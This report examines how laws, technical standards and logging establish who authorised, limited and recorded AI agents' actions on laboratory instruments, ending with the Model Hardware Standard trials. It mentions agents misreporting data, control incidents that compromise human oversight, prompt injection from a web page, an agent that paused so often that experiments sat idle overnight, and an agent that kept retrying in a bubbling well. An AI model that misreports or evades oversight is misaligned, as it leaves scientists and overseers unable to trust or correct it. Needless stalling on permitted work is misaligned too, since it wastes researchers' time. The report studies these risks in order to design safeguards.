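The US rule on research misconduct, 42 CFR Part 93, deals with alleged misconduct after it has happened. It applies to research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the NIH, and institutions have had to follow its latest revision since January 2026. It defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. Falsification includes manipulating equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the research record does not accurately represent the research. An institution can find misconduct only if someone departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

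An agent cannot be accused under this rule, because a respondent has to be an individual. If the liver-cell agent wrote "24 hours" in its summary and a scientist published that figure, investigators would have to decide what the scientist knew. The revised rule defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A scientist who had seen the agent misreport exposure times before and did not check would be much more likely to be found reckless than one who had no reason to suspect an error.

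The investigators would need the instrument's record to establish the true exposure time. Once an allegation leads to an inquiry, the institution must secure the relevant records, but Part 93 does not require a laboratory to have created an action log. If a scientist knowingly destroys records after learning of the allegation, investigators can treat this as evidence of misconduct, but they cannot draw that inference if the laboratory never logged the agent's commands. Part 93 provides a process for investigating misconduct and serious consequences for it, but whether investigators can establish who authorised an action, what limits applied and what happened depends on the records the laboratory kept.

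### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the only law discussed here that was written for AI, but it will apply to few laboratory agents. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a university built only to run its own experiments would probably be exempt. GPT-5 would not be, because OpenAI developed it for general use. The Act's introductory text confirms that systems not built solely for research remain subject to the law when researchers use them.

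The EU AI Act's duties on logging and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, education, credit and policing, but it does not list choosing experiments. A laboratory agent could still be high-risk if it served as a safety component of certain regulated products.

For a high-risk system, Article 12 requires automatic logging of events throughout the system's life, and the companies that supply or use it must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement is close to King's objection to nominal approvers, since an on-call student with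 no power to stop the robots would not meet it. However, the Act does not require a log to link each action to the person who delegated it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

### Control incidents

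On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices that define a control incident. The Vanguard USA reports that the definition covers incidents in which highly capable agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an adversary directed, and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or measures for human oversight. The agencies aim the practices mainly at organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that the practices create no legal duty to report.

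### The rules compared

The table shows how far each rule would help an institution that it covers to answer the three questions about an agent's action.

| Rule | Who authorised it? | What limits applied? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Named signers, but no category for agents | Access and the permitted order of steps | Time-stamped changes to required records |
| Good laboratory practice | The study director, by signature | The protocol and its amendments | Data, deviations and reasons for changes |
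| Annex 11 (2025 draft) | Users with personal accounts | Approved settings and access rights | A full trail of manual actions; agents unclear |
| Annex 22 (2025 draft) | An expert who approves the model's intended use | No generative models in critical work | Test results and some records of human review |
| Biosafety and animal approvals | The investigator and a committee, for the project | Hazards, animals and procedures | Mainly accidents and violations |
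| 42 CFR Part 93 | No record required | No record required | Only what existing records show |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Assigned overseers, but not who delegated each action | The supplier's instructions for use | Automatic logs, normally kept for at least six months |

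## What technical standards can enforce and record

Where the rules leave record-keeping to a laboratory, it can do much of it in the software between its AI agent and its instruments. If every command passes through that software, the software can refuse a command and record the refusal. The checks it can make depend on what the laboratory's technical standards can express.

If an agent sends a heater the command "set the temperature to 60 °C" at 3 a.m., the software should check whose authority the agent is acting under, whether it may use the heater, whether the heater is free and fit to use, and whether 60 °C is within limits before heating starts. It should then record the result of each check and what the heater did.

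### One request, check by check

No widely used standard covers all of these checks. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Lab Agent Protocol (LAP), which would cover most of them, but nobody has yet implemented it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller set of checks that a group in Toronto built around a real instrument, which separates mixtures and identifies the molecules by mass. Together, the two papers show how software could handle the request to the heater.

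The software must first establish whose authority an agent acts under. In Toronto, a scientist logs in and shares a project workspace with the agent. Each request from the agent includes a token, a piece of data that carries the scientist's project limits to the backend, the software that manages the experimental records. The agent therefore cannot use samples from a project the scientist has no right to access. The system attributes each action to the scientist who owns the workspace, so a heater's log would also have to show whether an agent sent the command.

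In Toronto, the program that runs the agent checks permissions by confirming that nobody has pressed the emergency stop, that a researcher has switched on agent execution, and that the request fits the limits an expert approved for the campaign. The backend then confirms that the sample exists and opens a record of the measurement before it queues the job, so there is a record even if the job later fails.

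LAP would also determine whether a person must approve the action. Each instrument publishes a signed description of its operations and gives each operation a safety class. Heating a tube to 60 °C would probably fall into class S1, for routine and reversible operations, which need no approval. Class S2 covers operations that use up an irreplaceable sample or are costly or hard to reverse. These require either a person's confirmation or a standing policy. Class S3 covers hazards such as lasers and high pressure, and always requires a confirmation signed by a safety authority. Emergency stops have their own class, S0, and bypass the other checks.

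An S3 confirmation contains a hash of the exact settings, which is a short, fixed-length value computed from them that will almost certainly change if they do. If a person approves 60 °C and the agent sends 90 °C, the hashes do not match and the instrument's software refuses the command. Each confirmation works only once. A confirmation would be unusually good evidence of who authorised what, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a safety authority who signs without reading the request defeats the mechanism. A laboratory could also defeat it by labelling a hazardous operation S1, because the signature on the instrument's description would still be valid.

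Classes are assigned to operations, but the harm often depends on the sample. Heating a tube of buffer and heating the last piece of a patient's tissue would fall into the same class unless the laboratory added its own rule.

The heater must also be available. LAP requires the agent to hold a lease, which is an exclusive booking. The lease expires unless the agent renews it, so an agent that crashes cannot block the heater for long. A lease can also include a spending cap. The instrument's software would refuse the request if the heater's calibration had expired or a safety interlock was open. In Toronto, a service on the instrument's own computer claims the instrument, confirms that the method is on an approved list, and checks the queue and the instrument's state.

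The last check is on the requested value. If the heater's description gives a maximum of 95 °C, its software accepts 60 °C and rejects 600 °C. LAP would return the limit with the refusal so that the agent could revise its plan. This is convenient, but an agent that asked for 600 °C by mistake may then ask for 95 °C, which is also wrong.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

Heater software with a 95 °C limit rejects an agent's request for 600 °C whether the agent misread a paper or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The software only has to compare the two numbers. A line in the agent's prompt telling it to stay below 95 °C cannot guarantee the same result, because the model has to interpret the line correctly and then follow it, and the fault may be in that reasoning.

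This protection works only if the agent has no other route to the instrument and cannot change the rule. In Toronto, the agent service is the only route from the laboratory's server to the instrument's computer. A check in the program that runs the agent is outside the model, but if the agent could run code in the same place, that check would be easier to bypass than one on the instrument's computer. It is sensible to repeat the important checks close to the hardware and to keep physical interlocks in case the software there is faulty.

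A check outside the model catches only requests that break a rule. If an experiment needed 37 °C and the agent asked for 60 °C, the heater would accept the command because 60 °C is within its equipment limits, and the sample would be spoiled. To prevent this, someone would have to set a narrower temperature limit for that experiment, and the software would have to apply it.

### Checking the whole plan

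Some mistakes are visible only across several steps. Acetone boils at 56 °C, so if one robot seals acetone in a tube and another heats the tube to 60 °C, pressure builds and the tube may leak or burst, even though both robots stay within their own limits.

LAP would deal with this by having the first instrument attach its software's information about the sample's condition, such as that it reacts with air. A coordinating program, which can follow the whole sequence, would compare that information with the next instrument's limits. This check would help only if someone had recorded that the tube was sealed and contained acetone. An agent connected directly to a single instrument would have no coordinating program to make the comparison.

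A schema-gated workflow checks requests against a schema, which is a machine-readable description of what a valid request must contain. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that nothing should run until a complete plan, including the dependencies between its steps, passes this check. The language model has "conversational authority" to interpret a request, ask questions and suggest steps, but only the check has "execution authority", which determines what runs. The scientist can change her mind freely while talking to the model, and the laboratory still gets a fixed, versioned plan that a person can inspect before approving it.

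Strickland and colleagues based the proposal on interviews with 18 experts from ten industrial organisations, who wanted both flexible conversation and repeatable execution. The interviewees all came through the professional network of Intellegens, the company where most of the team work, and may have been unusually interested in such tools. The team then used language models from three families to rate 20 existing systems on these two qualities, and none scored highly on both. The ratings agreed closely across 15 separate sessions, but that does not show they were right. The proposed design still needs an empirical test, and it concerns computational workflows, in which a failed step wastes computing time rather than a sample.

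In another design, described in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), the model produces only a structured statement of what the user wants, and ordinary code builds the workflow from it. People must approve the workflow before it runs. Building it in code makes a malformed plan less likely, but the agent can do only what somebody has already written code to build. AutoDNA's agents, which wrote their own procedures, would lose much of their freedom under this design, whereas a schema would let them compose new plans from permitted steps.

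Neither approach would necessarily stop the acetone accident. A schema that lists only temperatures and times would accept a plan to heat a sealed tube of acetone, because the plan would be complete and every value would be in range. Someone who knows chemistry has to add a field for the tube's contents and the rule about boiling points.

### SiLA 2 and the case against it

SiLA 2 is an open standard for connecting laboratory devices from different manufacturers. According to *SiLA 2 Add-on*, a manual from the manufacturer CETONI, the device usually acts as a server and the control software as its client. Each server has Features, which describe what the device can do. A heater's Feature might include a command to set a target temperature, and the description can state the unit and the range of values the command accepts. According to SLAS, a society for laboratory automation, software can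 discover SiLA 2 devices on a network automatically, and the community has developed open-source code in four languages.

Zhu and colleagues argue that this is not enough for an AI agent. Their criticisms are that:

- manufacturers fix the descriptions when they design the device, so an agent cannot negotiate with it during a run;
- SiLA 2 cannot express physical safety limits or a hazard class for each operation;
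- a client cannot reserve a device for its exclusive use;
- results do not have to include a structured estimate of uncertainty;
- the standard assumes a client that already has the exact command, so it does nothing to help an agent turn a goal into one.

The criticism about reservations is too strong, because SiLA 2 has an optional Feature called LockController. A client locks the server with an identifier and attaches that identifier to its later commands, and the server refuses protected commands from anyone else. Armin submitted code for it to a SiLA repository five years before the LAP paper and described it as a core Feature (*LockController Implementation*, 2021). Later that year, sila_python's *LockController example* (2021) tested how well the project's Python software could use it. But a manufacturer may leave the Feature out, so an agent cannot count on every device having a lock.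 LAP would require a lease for any instrument that needs exclusive use.

A SiLA 2 description can state that a heater accepts nothing above 95 °C, so a command for 600 °C can be rejected. But it has no standard way to mark operations as routine or dangerous, so software cannot tell from the description alone which commands need a person's approval. This matters more with an agent than with a fixed script, because a person can read the script beforehand and identify the dangerous step.

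Technical standards' lack of help with goals matters least for enforcing limits and recording commands. A heater should reject a request for 600 °C if that exceeds its limit, whether the request comes from a script or a language model. An investigator needs the command that reached the heater more than the conversation that produced it.

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* notes that this assessment of SiLA 2 comes from a competing project. But LAP's designers do not intend to replace SiLA 2. A LAP program would sit above the device and translate approved requests into SiLA 2 commands. Their own comparison lists SiLA 2 as mature and supported by several manufacturers, and LAP as having no implementation. A laboratory that needs these checks now could add its own similar program above SiLA 2 and keep its existing devices.

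### OPC UA LADS

OPC UA is a communication standard that factories use to connect machines and software. The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS), released in January 2024, adapts it to laboratories. LADS describes a device's working parts, programs, results and operating states in a common form, and can include its calibration status. An agent's software could therefore check whether the heater is ready and calibrated before requesting 60 °C.

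LADS builds on a more general device specification that includes an optional lock. According to the OPC Foundation's *InitLock Method*, while one application holds the lock, the server should reject other applications' attempts to change the device, although they can usually still read from it. The lock expires if the application holding it is inactive for too long. In the OPC Foundation's locking model, the lock also records which application and user hold it and how much time remains.

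OPC UA can also link a user to permissions. Under the OPC Foundation's *AuthorizationServices*, a client presents a user's identity and receives an access token that lists the user's roles. One role might allow a user to read temperatures and another to change them. As with the FDA's electronic records, the agent needs its own user account for the heater's record to distinguish the agent's commands from the scientist's.

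### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a general standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. Anthropic released it in 2024 and donated it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. A laboratory can present a heater to an agent as an MCP tool, with a plain-language description and a schema for the temperature.

MCP's authorisation rules are optional in the November 2025 version. A server that uses them over a network follows OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets a program act for a user without receiving the user's password. The agent's software obtains an access token from an authorisation server and presents it with each request. The MCP server must confirm that the token was issued for it and must not pass the token to another service. If the token does not cover the requested action, the server can refuse the request and state which extra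 permission the agent would need.

These rules mainly concern authority. They prevent a token for the laboratory's literature search from also working on the heater. But the people who build the server choose the names and meanings of the permissions, so "control heater" might permit both 60 °C and 600 °C. The rules also do not apply when a tool runs as a local program on the same computer as the agent, because the tool then takes its credentials from the local environment. Laboratories often connect instruments this way and must then arrange their own controls.

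MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but under the specification these labels are only hints, and agents' software should not trust them unless they come from a trusted server. A heater's limits, for example, have to come from the tool's own code or from a layer below it, such as the drivers of Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, which agents can reach through MCP.

The table compares what each specification can express. LAP is included as a design only.

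| Specification | Whose authority? | Free and fit? | Within limits? | What goes on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLA 2 | Optional login and access tokens | Optional lock; device state where a Feature reports it | Units and ranges in the Feature | Mostly left to the laboratory |
| OPC UA LADS | Users and their roles | Optional lock, device state and calibration | Units and ranges | Results, and who holds the lock |
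| MCP | Optional access tokens on network connections | Left to the tool | The tool's schema and code | Left to the laboratory |
| Schema-gated workflow | An inspectable plan that a person can approve | Only if the schema includes it | The complete plan, including links between steps | A versioned record of each run |
| LAP (design) | Authenticated sender, with signed approval for some actions | Lease, calibration and interlocks | The instrument's declared limits | Signed results with settings, calibration and uncertainty |

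### Giving an agent authority of its own

An access token may show only that a request carries a scientist's permission. To establish who authorised an AI agent's action, an institution also needs evidence that the scientist gave that agent permission to act for her. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding this evidence to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems behind many "log in with" buttons.

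Their design uses three credentials. One identifies the scientist, and another identifies the agent and describes its properties. The third is a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do for the scientist and until when. When the agent requests 60 °C, the heater's software can check the signatures on all three and confirm that the token covers the heater and has not expired. The scientist can withdraw the token without changing her own password or cutting off another agent.

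South and colleagues also discuss permissions first written as ordinary sentences, such as "use the heaters tonight, but leave the tissue samples alone". A model could turn this into machine-readable rules, which a person could review before they took effect. The review is essential because the model might drop the second half of the sentence, and the software would then enforce the incomplete rule as written.

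A delegation token would make it much easier to identify the person who let an agent act, but it would not show that the person was entitled to do so or understood what they were allowing. A university would still need its own list of who may delegate the use of which instruments, and that list would have to be current when the agent acted.

NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and took comments until 2 April. The paper sets no requirements for laboratories, but proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations could use existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, to identify agents, limit their access and trace their actions to the people behind them. In the same month NIST began a wider initiative on standards for AI agents,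 which includes research on agent security and identity.

### Recording who acted for whom

Once the heater has acted, the laboratory needs to connect the event to its sample, its result and the people responsible. PROV, a model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for this. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a tube or a data file. An activity is something that happens over time, such as heating. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, so it can be a person, an institution or software.

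Slightly simplified, the record of the heating could contain these four lines:

```
used(heating_12, tube_3)
wasGeneratedBy(warmed_tube_3, heating_12)
wasAssociatedWith(heating_12, lab_agent, plan_4)
actedOnBehalfOf(lab_agent, scientist_7, heating_12)
```

The first two lines record that the heating started with tube 3 and produced a warmed tube. PROV treats the warmed tube as a new entity, which lets a reader distinguish a measurement made before heating from one made afterwards. The third line connects the laboratory's AI agent to the heating and to the plan it followed. The last line records that the AI agent acted for scientist 7 in this activity. Under PROV's definition of delegation, the scientist keeps some responsibility for the outcome. If a later line records that a published measurement was derived from the warmed tube, a reader can follow the links from that measurement back to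 the scientist.

Any program with access to the record could write an "actedOnBehalfOf" statement, so the laboratory should attach the delegation token as evidence. The relation also leaves out the terms of the delegation, so plan 4 has to contain the limits that applied at 3 a.m. If somebody edits the plan the next day, the laboratory must save the edited version as a new entity and leave the old one unchanged.

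PROV is less convenient for refusals. If the heater's software rejects a request for 600 °C, there is no heating or warmed tube to describe. A laboratory could record the rejected request as its own activity, but it is simpler to keep refusals in the action log and use PROV to trace the results.

LAP would store much of the same information with each measurement. Each result would have to include its units, uncertainty and calibration, the exact settings, the time, the version of the instrument's software and any approval token. A signature on the result would let another laboratory confirm which laboratory issued it and that nobody had changed it since. Most published numbers come with less information than this, but records attached to results would still contain little about commands that produced no result.

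### Making alterations visible

An action log is useful evidence only if an investigator can tell whether somebody has changed it. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the resulting hash. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0).

In this example, a toy hash function H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits of the result. The chain starts at 0, and the log contains three temperature settings: 37, 60 and 25.

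- h(1) = 31 × 0 + 37 = 37
- h(2) = 31 × 37 + 60 = 1207, which becomes 207
- h(3) = 31 × 207 + 25 = 6442, which becomes 442

If somebody later changes the 60 to 50, the second hash becomes 197 and the third becomes 132, although nobody touched the third entry. An investigator who recalculates the chain will find that the hashes don't match the stored ones from the second entry onwards.

The toy function is easy to cheat, because changing the last entry to 335 would bring the final hash back to 442. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found a practical way to produce two different entries with the same hash.

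Even with a good hash function, a person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash so that the chain is still consistent. The laboratory therefore needs to keep some of the hashes where that person cannot alter them, for example by sending the latest one to another institution every hour. If somebody rewrites the 3 a.m. entry the next morning, the hash sent at 4 a.m. will no longer match the log. The same comparison would reveal that somebody had deleted entries from the end of the log, unless all of those entries were added after the last hash was sent.

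A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the heater's sensor reads 60 °C while a badly seated tube stays at 52 °C, the log will record 60 °C and the chain will preserve that number. The chain also cannot prove that the log is complete. If a technician lifts the lid and no sensor detects it, or if the software never logs refusals, the remaining entries will still form a valid chain. An investigator needs independent evidence to find the error or the gap, such as a second thermometer in the tube or a camera above the bench.

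## One standard, different delegated decisions: the first Model Hardware Standard trials

On 27 August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which puts some of these checks into the driver of each instrument. Anthropic had developed it with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Several laboratories and companies had already connected their instruments through MHS, and they left very different decisions to their agents.

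### Commands, reference files and limits

An MHS driver accepts two basic kinds of command. A "read" command gets a value from a device, such as a heater's temperature, and a "write" command sets one. According to Anthropic, every device also appears on the network in the same format, so an agent can find a heater and use it without a translator program made for that heater.

An agent needs to know facts about a device as well as its commands. To move a robotic arm safely, for example, it has to know the arm's weight, which may be in a paper manual or known from memory by the person who usually runs the machine. A user can write such facts into the driver in ordinary language or have an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

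Agents can send commands through MCP, a command line or code files. A code file lets the agent script a series of commands that runs without further reasoning, which suits jobs that are very long or too fast for a language model. According to *Holding the Light* (2026), a report by QuEra, a quantum computing company that took part in the trials, MHS enforces each device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. These limits should therefore apply to scripts too.

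Someone still has to choose each limit. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that Virginie Ruetten, who images zebrafish at Janelia, notes that under MHS an agent cannot accidentally apply too much laser power and bleach a sample. A power that bleaches one sample may be harmless to another, so the laser limit has to come from someone who knows the sample, and the laser's manufacturer usually doesn't.

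Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, reports that MHS works with models from any company. Laboratories have to apply for access. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after it has built more safety evaluations with its partners, but on 20 November 2026 its website still described MHS as a research preview. *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis of the launch by the technology company noze, found no public specification, licence, conformance tests or written security model on 29 August. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* also reports a search that found no independent security evaluation.

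All the results below come from participants, who chose what to publish. Some of them sell the equipment or software involved. They published several failures, which makes their accounts more believable but does not replace independent testing.

### Who decided what in three laboratories

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used MHS for a dose-response experiment, which measures the effect of a substance at a series of dilutions and fits a curve to the results. Their agent coordinated a liquid handler, a robotic arm, a plate reader and several cameras, spread over three computers with incompatible interfaces. The plate reader had no programming interface, so the team wrote a driver that operated the windows on the screen. According to noze, writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, while a typical vendor installation takes several weeks.

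Before the experiment, the team set up six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. noze calls this a small sample and the only published evidence on safe behaviour from the trials. If the team tried each fault once and the six attempts were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. All six faults concerned whether the equipment was ready, so they did not test whether the system would block a request that the machines could carry out safely but the researchers had not allowed.

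The agent then ran the experiment with a coloured dye in place of a drug, starting from a top concentration of 200 µg/mL. At the highest concentrations the signal saturated, meaning it stopped rising with the amount of dye, and the curve fitted the data poorly, with an R² below 0.9 (a perfect fit is 1). The agent rejected the curve, discarded the plate and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate with a top concentration of 100 µg/mL. It accepted the second curve, and nobody gave it any input at any point.

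The team had designed the workflow to allow this, so the agent was using discretion that people had given it. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* divides that discretion into three permissions: to judge whether a measurement is good enough, to use up a fresh plate, and to change an experimental parameter during a campaign. It also notes that the published account does not explain how the team set each permission's limits or who approved them. An outsider can find out what the agent did, but not how many more plates it could have used or how far it could have lowered the concentration.

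That boundary matters scientifically because an agent that may repeat an experiment until the curve looks good will eventually get a good-looking curve, even from a bad method. Saturation was a physical reason for one repeat, and an expert would probably have made the same choice. But readers can judge whether the repeat was justified only if the laboratory keeps the data from the rejected plate.

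At the University of Washington, doctoral student Zihao Song left the corresponding decision to a person. He used MHS to supervise qPCR, which copies a target piece of DNA through repeated heating and cooling while the instrument measures how much there is. The agent watches the growth curve, recognises when the reaction has gone far enough and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent halts the reaction and sets the instrument to hold at 4 °C.

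In its one-sentence summary of this work, Anthropic describes the agent itself as halting the procedure "at the right moment". The agent did send the command, but the researcher authorised the stop, and anyone relying on the summary would attribute that decision to the software. A drawback of the arrangement is that someone has to be available when the curve reaches that point.

At QuEra, neither an agent nor a person made the decisions during operation. Its quantum computers use lasers to control individual atoms, and each laser has to hold an exact frequency. A knock or a temperature change can shift a laser to a neighbouring frequency, where it stays stable and looks locked even though the frequency is wrong. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to correct it and has sometimes had to drive in at night to do so.

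QuEra gave the problem to Claude, Anthropic's model, on a test system with about $0.7 million of hardware. According to noze, four instances of the model worked in a loop: one proposed an improvement to the recovery procedure, one wrote it into a script, one ran the script on the laser and one read the log. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight with nobody present. The result was an ordinary program that reads the instruments, identifies the kind of disturbance and carries out the matching recovery. It reports success only if the signal confirms a lock and the wavelength matches an absolute reference.

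In the final test, the engineers disturbed the laser 700 times, 100 times in each of seven ways, and the script recovered it 695 times (99.3%). The company's earlier script, written by hand, had worked about 58% of the time. All five failures had the same cause, which was related to the condition of the rig, and the script never reported a wrong lock as a success. QuEra also reports that the laser lost its frequency by itself 43 times during the trial and that the system recovered it every time.

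These are the strongest figures from any of the MHS trials, but no model was making decisions when QuEra measured them. They are good evidence that an agent can write a reliable script under close supervision, but little evidence about how well an agent decides what to do next, which is what Carnegie Mellon's agent had to do. It is also easier to establish who authorised the script's actions. A person could read every branch before installing it, so whoever approved the installation approved each of those choices.

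QuEra left much more to the agent in a second task, which used the same standard and the same kind of laser. Claude itself adjusted the twelve settings that determine how quiet and stable the lock is, over roughly 12,500 evaluations. The setup detected and reversed any setting that dropped the lock. The lock had previously dropped 1.6 times an hour, but it never dropped during a 19-hour test of the final settings. QuEra plans to package this work as a standalone tool too, but in August the process still used the agent.

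During development, Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night because nobody was there to answer. QuEra (2026) states in its press release that engineers "reviewed every step". If hundreds of attempts ran unattended, the engineers must have reviewed many of them the next day, after the laser had already moved, so their review was useful supervision but not approval.

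### One request, three policies

Enforcement software compares a request with a policy, which here means the set of permissions and limits that somebody has given it. In symbols:

decision = check(request, state, policy)

If two laboratories run the same code and receive the same request in the same state, meaning their equipment and samples are in the same condition, their decisions can differ only because their policies differ. The code cannot determine which policy is right, because it receives the policy before it starts.

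Carnegie Mellon's experiment can show what this means in practice. Suppose the agent has the poor curve in front of it and makes a single request: reject the curve, take a fresh plate and lower the top concentration to 100 µg/mL. The enforcement code looks up each part of the request in the policy and then does this:

```
if any part is "no":         refuse the request
else if any part is "ask":   wait for a named person
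else:                        run it
```

The table gives three invented policies and the decision that follows from each.

| Part of the request | Broad policy | Ask-first policy | Fixed-design policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a curve with R² below 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use a fresh plate | Yes, up to two | Yes, up to two | No |
| Lower the top concentration to 100 µg/mL | Yes, anywhere from 50 to 200 | Ask | No |
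| **Decision** | **Run** | **Wait** | **Refuse** |

Under the broad policy, the repeat starts at once, as it did at Carnegie Mellon, and the person who approved the policy is accountable for it. Under the ask-first policy, the software holds the request until a scientist responds, perhaps at eight the next morning, and that scientist is accountable for the new concentration. The software has to hold the whole request, because if it let the agent take the plate and stopped only at the concentration, the robot could leave a fresh plate drying on the bench all night. Under the fixed-design policy, the software rejects the request and records the rejection, and a person finds the poor curve in the morning.

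The equipment is equally safe in all three cases. The liquid handler can prepare either concentration, so its own limits do not affect the outcome.

The best policy depends on circumstances outside the machine. Plates of dye are cheap, so the broad policy is sensible for a demonstration. A laboratory working with the last of a patient's sample would want the fixed-design policy, or at least its rule on plates. If the experiment is one of ten that compare different drugs over the same range, changing the range for one drug could spoil the comparison, so someone who knows about the other nine should decide whether to change it. A liquid handler's reference file would not normally contain any of this information, and anyone who added it would be deciding what to delegate.

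The choice of standard still matters. A driver that has information only about its own device can enforce a maximum volume, but it cannot count the plates used across a campaign. A laboratory that wanted a limit of two plates would need coordinating software to keep count, and a busy laboratory might not set it up.

### Could the standard decide after all?

Many laboratories will probably never write a policy and will accept whatever limits come with the instruments they buy. Forlini quotes Anthropic's Alek Kemeny looking forward to devices that scientists can buy and use "out of the box", and QuEra says agents inherit each device's bounds "by default". If so, the standard, or the manufacturer that fills it in, does decide the limits in practice.

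This prediction is largely right, and that is good for equipment limits, because a manufacturer knows better than most scientists how fast its robotic arm can safely move. Decisions that the defaults do not mention are the problem. If no rule covers the top concentration, the agent may change it, and a laboratory that accepted the defaults has delegated the choice without noticing. It is still the laboratory's decision, though a careless one. It would be better if the software refused by default to use up samples or change an experimental design until a named person had set a rule.

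MHS lets an agent interview the user and help write the facts from which the driver produces the reference file. An agent may therefore help draft the description of its own limits, so someone should compare the file with the instrument before relying on it.

A regulator could also write the policy. Legislators and agencies already do so for some hazards, and a standard could distribute their rules to thousands of laboratories at once. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, and such functions may need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to check products.

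This would settle some decisions, and probably should, since no laboratory needs the freedom to let an agent override an emergency stop. But the regulator would then be making those decisions, and an investigator could ask it to justify the rule. The standard would only pass the rule to the instrument. A rule for every laboratory also can't account for how many plates one of them has left, or whether a drop from 200 to 100 µg/mL would ruin its comparison. A regulator could require each laboratory to have someone decide such things, much as good laboratory practice requires a study director, but it couldn't sensibly decide them itself.

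The trials offer discouraging evidence about a more appealing idea, which is to let the agent judge when to ask. A good technician does not need a list of every situation that calls for a phone call, and a capable model might not need one either, but QuEra's agent asked so often that it lost whole nights. QuEra considered too much caution better than too little, which is reasonable when the result is an idle laser, but less so if living cells are dying in the meantime.

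At the biotechnology company Genentech, the agent failed to ask when it should have. Its task was to find the best speed for transferring liquids in a test that measures protein. It mostly did this well, settling on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a thick protein solution, which Genentech's specialists considered reasonable. It also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip. Then bubbles in the protein solution caused an error. The agent treated it as a software fault and tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. People had to intervene, as Buntz (2026) also reports in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*. Once they explained that it should move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run.

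An agent can only ask about a risk it recognises. Two anecdotes from different laboratories can't establish how often models get this wrong, and newer models may do better. Still, the mistakes call for different remedies. A laboratory can let an agent ask more questions than the policy requires, because the extra questions only take time. If the agent may also skip a question the policy requires, its judgement overrides the policy, and someone should have decided to allow that.

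### How much to leave to the agent

Anthropic has the most ambitious vision, in which experiments run around the clock while agents reason through each step, adjust parameters and sometimes recover from hardware errors without help. Arco Bast, the Janelia scientist whose method of keeping a microscope's whole state in shared memory led to MHS, told Buntz that once everything is connected, running an experiment "looks like asking Claude to start it". But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical and spatial reasoning still needs expert oversight. That oversight is hard to provide overnight, so a laboratory would need to keep an expert on call or restrict overnight work to tasks that depend little on such reasoning.

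The case for delegating more is partly economic. Song estimates that designing a protein on a computer can cost about one cent, while testing it at the bench takes roughly $100 and a week of labour. He also described changing plates at 4 a.m. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that a laboratory should therefore compare a proposed agent with its current practice, including the errors and delays, and not with an infallible person. That is the right comparison, but so far the trials mostly report time saved. Carnegie Mellon's experiments ran about three times faster, but that doesn't show whether the agent made better or worse decisions than the people who used to make them.

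noze favours using the agent to produce a script and then taking it out of the loop, and claims to see this pattern in every trial. The claim goes too far. Carnegie Mellon's agent judged the curve during the run, QuEra's tuning still used an agent in August, and Song's agent watched live reactions. It is good advice for a task that recurs, though, because a person can check a script once and then use it a thousand times. Even Carnegie Mellon's decision could have been a written rule: if the highest wells saturate and R² is below 0.9, halve the top concentration and repeat once. The outcome that day would have been the same, and the choice would have had an author.

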